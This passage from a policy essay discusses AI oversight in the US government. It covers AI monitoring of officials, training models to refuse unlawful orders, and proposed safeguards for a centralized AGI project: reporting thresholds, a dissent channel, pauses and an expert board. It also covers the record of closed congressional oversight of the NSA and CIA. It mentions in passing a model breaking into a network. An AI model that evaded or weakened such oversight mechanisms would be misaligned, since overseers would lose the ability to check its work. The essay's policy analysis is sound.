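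Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the panel on Deeks's book that a president could use AI to monitor workers across the executive branch for compliance with his priorities. This would threaten the independence that Carpenter admired in the Post Office officials who refused to serve Roosevelt's political purposes. Rozenshtein also thought that AI could help government lawyers and make administration more lawful. But a lawyer with excellent AI advice must still be willing to give the president an unwelcome answer, and Lederman said at the same event that intelligence officials now had to give the president "the intel he wants or be fired".

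Models could be trained to refuse unlawful orders, as firms already train their commercial models to decline some requests, and this would partly replace the lost human check. But the Pentagon does not want suppliers to decide what its models refuse, as its dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI showed. Legislators could settle part of this conflict by specifying a few orders that no government system may carry out and having independent testers check that the systems refuse them.

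The danger that Davidson and his colleagues describe depends on AI systems that can replace most of the people in a government or army. Maven and GenAI.mil still need people to run them, and some officials showed that they can refuse when they delayed the removal of Claude. But if a government waits for full automation before acting, there may be few people left who can object.

### Safeguards for a single state-run project

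Some people expect the US government to bring the development of the most advanced AI into one project under its direct control. No known American programme does this, including the Genesis Mission. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, but takes no position on whether it should happen.

Technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever they increased its effective computing power by a set factor. Effective computing power takes account of better methods as well as more hardware. If a project increased it 64-fold in stages, reporting at every doubling would produce six reports, and reporting at every fourfold increase would produce three. The reporting thresholds would be set below the level at which work had to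 stop, so that leaders had time to act.

Staff could raise safety concerns through a protected channel and remain anonymous by having someone else represent them. The channel would have to resolve disputes, not just record them. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, while a separate team estimated how large those risks were. A board of technical experts would sit above them, with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models.

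Hastings-Woodhouse suggests handling urgent warnings with an adapted version of CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under an hour. According to a 1979 account, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it to its final recipients. An AI project that copied this arrangement exactly would let a security agency hold up warnings about its own work.

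The board is the most important of these proposals because the other safeguards mostly depend on the project's leaders taking bad news seriously. It would be much stronger than the June order's voluntary scheme. But the board's independence would depend on its members, and a president who could dismiss them might get around it, as the privacy board's loss of its quorum shows. The dissent channel works only while enough people remain on the project to notice a problem.

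### The case for secrecy and closed committees

Agencies often have a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as protecting the details of how a model broke into a network. Closed committees can check such work without exposing it. Their members can ask about details that no agency would discuss in public, and officials may answer more frankly off camera.

Closed oversight has a mixed record, with some real successes. In 2009 the secret surveillance court found that the NSA had repeatedly broken the rules on its collection of Americans' call records and had misdescribed the programme to the judges. For several months the court made the agency get approval for individual searches. The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff read more than six million pages about the CIA's interrogation of prisoners and concluded that the agency had misled the White House and Congress. They did so even though CIA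 officers searched computers the committee was using, for which the agency's director apologised.

The interrogation inquiry also shows how late such oversight can be. The CIA began the programme in 2002 but did not brief the full committee until 2006, and the committee published its findings in 2014, five years after Obama ended the programme. Some members knew about the collection of call records and objected, but could not tell the public why. Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government interpreted the law. Congress ended the bulk collection only in 2015, after Snowden revealed it.

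Closed oversight bodies seem better at catching an agency that breaks a known rule than at changing a rule the public has never seen. They could check whether the NSA applies its model threshold fairly, if they had their own testers. They would do less to settle whether agencies should be allowed to profile millions of Americans with purchased data, because members who objected could not explain their objections to voters.

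Congress could keep test questions and results secret while requiring agencies to publish the rules they follow. It already requires the government to review the surveillance court's most important opinions for release. Patel points out that although the published opinions are partly blacked out, the public has learned from them how some programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the law. She takes this as evidence that the government could reveal more about national security AI than people commonly assume.
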